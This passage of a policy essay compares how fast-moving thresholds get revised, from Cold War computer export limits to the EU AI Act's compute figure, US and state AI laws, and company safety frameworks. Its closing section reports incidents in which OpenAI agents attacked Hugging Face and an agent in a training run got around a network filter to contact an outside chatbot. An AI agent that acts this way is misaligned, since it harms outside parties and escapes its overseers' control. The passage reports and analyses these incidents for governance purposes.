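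None of these procedures would obviously have shortened the 21 years before October 2018, because each still depends on somebody making a proposal.

### The limits on fast computers

Unlike the potency of refrigerants and poisons, the power of computers roughly doubled every year or two, and export controls had to keep up. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, because the machines could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. CoCom closed in 1994 and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it two years later, but the American government continued to set its own limits.

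In the 1980s the allies measured a computer by how many bits it could process per second. From 1991 they used a formula that estimated its performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From January 1996, American companies generally needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China, Russia and India. The limit for military buyers was 2,000.

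Ordinary products reached these levels within a few years. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks, because the export rules treated the desktop computer like a supercomputer. Computer makers lobbied for higher limits, and Presidents Clinton and Bush announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002. The last raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. That was 27 times the civilian limit of six years earlier, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

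Congress tried to slow the increases. A 1997 law required the President to justify each one to Congress and then wait 180 days, but Congress later cut the wait to 60. A fixed waiting period that seems cautious when lawmakers write it can become hard to defend once the controlled product is sold in shops.

A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS could run the same weapons calculation in 2002 as in 1996, so the 27-fold rise in the limit did not reflect an equal fall in the danger from a given machine. But by 2002 such computers were much easier to buy, and the old limit kept them from few determined buyers and mainly cost American companies sales. That is a good reason to raise a limit that officials can no longer enforce, but it does not show that the machines below the new limit are safe. An official who raises an AI threshold because many companies have passed it would likewise need separate evidence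 that the systems below the new threshold are safe.

The unit of measurement, MTOPS, also became outdated. A buyer could link many permitted computers into a cluster that exceeded the limit, and the formula compared different kinds of processor poorly. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts high-precision calculations and weights them by type of processor. Officials who could change only the number would have had to keep a unit designed for older machines. A power to revise a FLOP threshold could fail for the same reason if it did not also let officials change what counts as a FLOP and which stages of a model's development are included.

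Governments can tighten such limits quickly as well. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions for China with slower links. A year later the US government, which did not need any other country's consent, dropped the limit on link speed and added a measure of performance relative to chip area.

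The computer limits therefore changed readily when the people deciding had a strong motive. Around 2000 the motive was largely commercial, and in 2022 and 2023 it was competition with China. Companies have an interest in raising an AI threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models, because each increase frees some of them from its duties. But a threshold meant to track a fixed danger has to fall as algorithms improve, and few companies would gain by asking for a lower one. Unless an official body must act on the evidence, or the law itself lowers the threshold over time, this second kind is much more likely than the first to go out of date.

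### Whether the comparison is fair

The faster lists differ from the chemical schedules in their politics as well as their rules. The Australia Group's participants broadly trust one another. Most shipping countries gain from common standards because they want their ships to be welcome in foreign ports. Ozone negotiators could offer reluctant countries money and extra time. A President can change an export limit without having to persuade a foreign government.

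Governments also choose voting rules according to what they could lose. They can accept a majority vote on refrigerants or lifeboats because they can tolerate losing, but they insist on consensus when a decision might weaken their armed forces. A quick procedure may therefore be partly a sign that the politics were already favourable, and copying it into an AI treaty would not make the politics of AI favourable.

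The comparisons within one institution are more reliable because much of the politics stayed the same. Tacit acceptance brought SOLAS amendments into force where the old rule had failed, and ozone adjustments have bound every party in about eight months without ratification. Both cases concern the stage after governments have agreed on a text. The Australia Group and the drug schedules are more informative about how long it takes anyone to bring a proposal, and easier rules made much less difference to that delay.

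Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons for AI in five security arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the American–Russian START treaties, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that bodies that rely heavily on consensus can become gridlocked and adapt poorly, and that an AI institution will need strong technical staff to notice breakthroughs and interpret tests of models. They also consider robust inspection essential.

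Their case studies cover each arrangement's purpose, powers, governance and breaches, but do not compare how quickly lists change under different rules. Wassenaar supports the warning about consensus, but it is one case, and Russia's hostility since the invasion explains much of what happened there. The drug schedules give firmer support to the advice about technical staff, because the WHO's experts can start the process and governments must accept their scientific findings. But experts also need evidence, and while the WHO can study seized drugs and hospital records, the OPCW's advisers had a whistleblower's book and a few old papers. An AI institution would need access to unreleased models to have evidence comparable to the WHO's.

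Wasil and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could borrow from the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A two-country agreement avoids the gridlock of a large body but depends on the relationship between its members. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of the series, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspections had already stopped, and the commission in which the two sides settled technical questions had not met since October 2021. A procedure for revising an AI threshold would also be useless if either government stopped taking part.

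## What has happened where AI thresholds can already be revised

The European Commission has been able to revise the AI Act's compute figure without a rival power's consent since the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Large member states and outside experts have urged it to do so, but in late November 2026 the figure was still 10^25 FLOP. American officials and AI companies have changed their rules faster, but mostly by replacing or withdrawing them rather than updating a number.

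| Rule | Who can change it | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | No change |
| EU guidelines on which models count as general-purpose | The Commission alone | Tenfold increase between the draft and the final version |
| US executive order, 10^26 FLOP | The Secretary of Commerce, or the President | Figure never changed; order revoked in January 2025 |
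| California's SB 53, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | No change; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature | A revenue test replaced a spending test before the law took effect |
| Company safety frameworks | The company | Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause; OpenAI promised a rewrite after an accident |

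### A power that could work in four months

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. But the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary, and Article 51 sets no deadline for reviewing the threshold.

The article gives two examples of developments that might call for a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the figure, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. In its published answers to questions about the law, the European Commission says the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models. That purpose favours raising it. The Commission adds that it could introduce further thresholds alongside the existing one.

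The Commission would make the change by a delegated act, which lets it alter a technical part of a law without new legislation. Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it notifies the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

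A finished draft could therefore become EU law in about four months, or seven if the Parliament or the Council asked for more time. An unopposed change to the chemical schedules takes almost a year. A valid objection defeats an EU act, whereas Russia could only delay the Novichok entries. But France or Germany could not block an EU change alone, and no government has to propose one. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power to make such changes.

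The European Commission says the scientific panel that can alert it to risky models also advises on how to classify them, and that the panel's expertise includes measuring compute.

### Two years without a change

The Commission came under pressure early to revise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has often warned about the dangers of AI, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to tell member states its intentions at a meeting on 18 September 2025.

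If the Commission had published a draft the day after that meeting and adopted it four weeks later, the new figure could have applied from mid-January 2026, or from mid-April with the longer objection period. Instead, it moved the work to the following year's agenda. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, on the basis of an internal note. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

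Meanwhile, European legislators amended the Act itself through the full legislative procedure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some of them until August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or change the 10^25 threshold. According to Bertuzzi's 2025 report, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of that reform. The quicker revision procedure, which was meant to avoid the need for full legislation, produced no change.

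The threshold does not seem to have been on the agenda in November either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a meeting of member states' representatives on 18 November that covered recent technical developments, help for small companies and experience with other parts of the Act. Its account of the meeting mentions no proposal to change the threshold.

The EU did not raise its threshold, even though two large governments wanted a higher figure on behalf of their companies and the Commission's own outside experts agreed with them. This counts against the idea that a threshold meant for the frontier would be easy to raise, which the American limits on computer exports had suggested by rising quickly when manufacturers wanted them to.

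Part of the explanation may be that a low threshold has done limited harm so far. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A company above the threshold can also argue that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on what the model can do. A developer with an ordinary model can therefore seek an exception, though doing so takes time and legal fees. If the threshold is too high, the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

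By late 2026 the politics had changed too. The Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were urging EU leaders to enforce the law in full, as Uuk reports. Raising the threshold then would have freed some developers from safety duties just as public concern was growing. Nobody has documented that this political change influenced the Commission, and it came too late to explain the delay in 2025.

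### What the Commission's outside experts advised

The most detailed advice came from 15 outside experts whom the Commission's research centre recruited in September 2024. They produced six studies, which the European Commission (2025) released together. One of these, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, though it does not represent the Commission's position. Lennart Heim, one of its co-authors, had earlier joined Leonie Koessler in arguing for using compute as a first filter.

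Erben and colleagues think the EU should use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At 10^25 it would cover too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The number is very uncertain, with their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator could hardly plan its hiring on that basis, and Erben and colleagues note that each assessment may take considerable expertise.

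A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But it would also exclude newer, more capable models trained with the same compute and better methods. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act. The 2026 model would still fall below the higher threshold, so it would not be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

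The recommendation makes sense only if the threshold is meant to identify frontier models, not to track a fixed level of ability. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many older models. They would rather rely on other rules as dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models.

Even for frontier models, a single increase would soon be outdated. The study estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold rise makes up for 17 to 20 months of growth. If the threshold had kept pace from December 2023, it would be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 three years later. This calculation is only an illustration, and growth has been uneven, but it means that when the experts proposed 10^26, that figure only made up for growth that had already happened.

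The study therefore suggests reviews twice a year. Officials would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Since compute roughly doubles every six months, each new threshold would have to allow for the growth expected before the next review. Training runs usually take two to six months, so the study also recommends publishing a range of likely future thresholds. The range would not bind the regulator, but companies could use it to plan.

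Erben and colleagues also consider setting the threshold by formula, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Officials would not have to decide on each change, but a leading company could shift the threshold for everyone by choosing when to disclose a large run. The threshold would also rise as companies spent more on training, even if better algorithms were making small models more dangerous.

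They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body whose staff would build up expertise, with provision for emergency changes, although companies would have less notice. They also ask whether regulators could pay for their own experiments, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time from a model to measure how much compute each one saves. Most researchers can't afford to run these experiments at frontier scale.

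This advice also goes out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models changed how developers divide their compute. If the Commission acts on the study in 2027, the analysis will be more than a year old.

### Changing the rule without changing the figure

The Commission quickly revised a different compute figure, the one that indicates whether a model is general-purpose. The AI Act puts lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, on all general-purpose models, but it gives no FLOP figure for what counts as one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP in a working paper it put out for consultation in 2025, then used 10^23, together with a test of what the model can generate, in the final guidelines it released on 18 July.

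That tenfold increase took about three months, needed no approval from the Parliament or the Council, and loosened the rule before the duties began to apply on 2 August. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company has good reason to follow them. The guidelines cannot change the 10^25 figure, and the text reproduced in PPC Land (2025) only restates it.

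They can, however, influence what goes into the total, which matters almost as much. The Act counts "cumulative" compute but doesn't specify how to count it in every case. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model. The total is 10^26 FLOP if the regulator adds up the compute of all ten, but only 10^25 if it counts just the largest, and 10^25 does not exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues prefer the second method because it is simpler, though they admit that a developer could use it to hide compute.

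A new kind of arithmetic could make a bigger difference. The standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues suggest that this figure might fall to 0.16 for one experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Their figure is rough because they derive it from energy use. A run that counts as 10^26 FLOP under the standard estimate would then count as 2.7 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. The standard-precision rule in the draft superintelligence treaty is meant to close this kind of gap.

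The experts would not count the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written, because other developers can reuse the data and officials can rarely tell which model wrote it. But an explanatory passage in the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Some changes are too small to show up under any method. A version of Llama 3.1 405B was trained further on examples of preferred answers, using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly one part in 80,000 of the original compute. Its average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but Erben and colleagues point out that similar training can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for safety. They would normally exempt so small an amount of compute from detailed tracking but let the regulator ask for tracking when the risk justified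 it.

### American figures and the people who can change them

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the first working example of such a threshold. The order let the Secretary of Commerce change the figure, but the detailed reporting rules that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 kept it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rules became final.

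The order had lasted 448 days. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report, a developer starting from GPT-4's level on the day Biden signed it would have needed about 14 months to reach the threshold, nearly as long as the order lasted. Nobody learned how well the Secretary's power would have worked once many models had passed the threshold. A new president removed it without any finding that 10^26 was too high or too low.

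California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the bill's main threshold. Under a second threshold, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new model.

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives the executive less power. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions still suit the technology, starting by 1 January 2027. Article 51 does not require such a regular review. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a bill to make them. The first deadline has not arrived, so it is not yet known whether legislators will follow the advice.

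New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for their most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test, like California's. New York thus changed its trigger before the law covered anyone. It did so because of political bargaining and a wish to match California, not because of new evidence about which developers are dangerous. The change also loosened the law for well-funded laboratories that spend heavily on training before they have much revenue.

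### Rules that a company can rewrite alone

AI companies can revise their safety frameworks without waiting for a legislature or a government. In principle, this makes the frameworks the easiest rules to keep current, but it also lets a company relax a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

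The case for the change is that a company that pauses alone may only let less careful developers overtake it. This worry is reasonable, and it also makes a national halt difficult if other countries continue. The objection is that a promise to pause is hardest to keep when competitors are close, so an exception for that situation removes most of the promise's force. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

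The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders may learn more from these than they did from a capability threshold, but the documents do not replace a commitment to stop. The revision changed what Anthropic would do in response to a danger, whereas most proposals for revisable thresholds concern which models the rules should cover.

OpenAI moved in the other direction after an accident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would revise its rules and had paused some of its training for two weeks. The report came 36 days after the attack ended, whereas governments took 226 days after the Salisbury attack just to propose a change to the chemical schedules.

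OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

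OpenAI made these restrictive decisions quickly, without waiting for a new framework, but they are also easy to undo. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it will judge for itself when that is. The trigger was similar to the one in the chemical case, since the company tightened its practices after its agents had harmed somebody else.

The EU now has some means of checking such revisions. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices after the incidents. But in their letter to EU leaders, the campaigners warn that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much compute a company says it has used.
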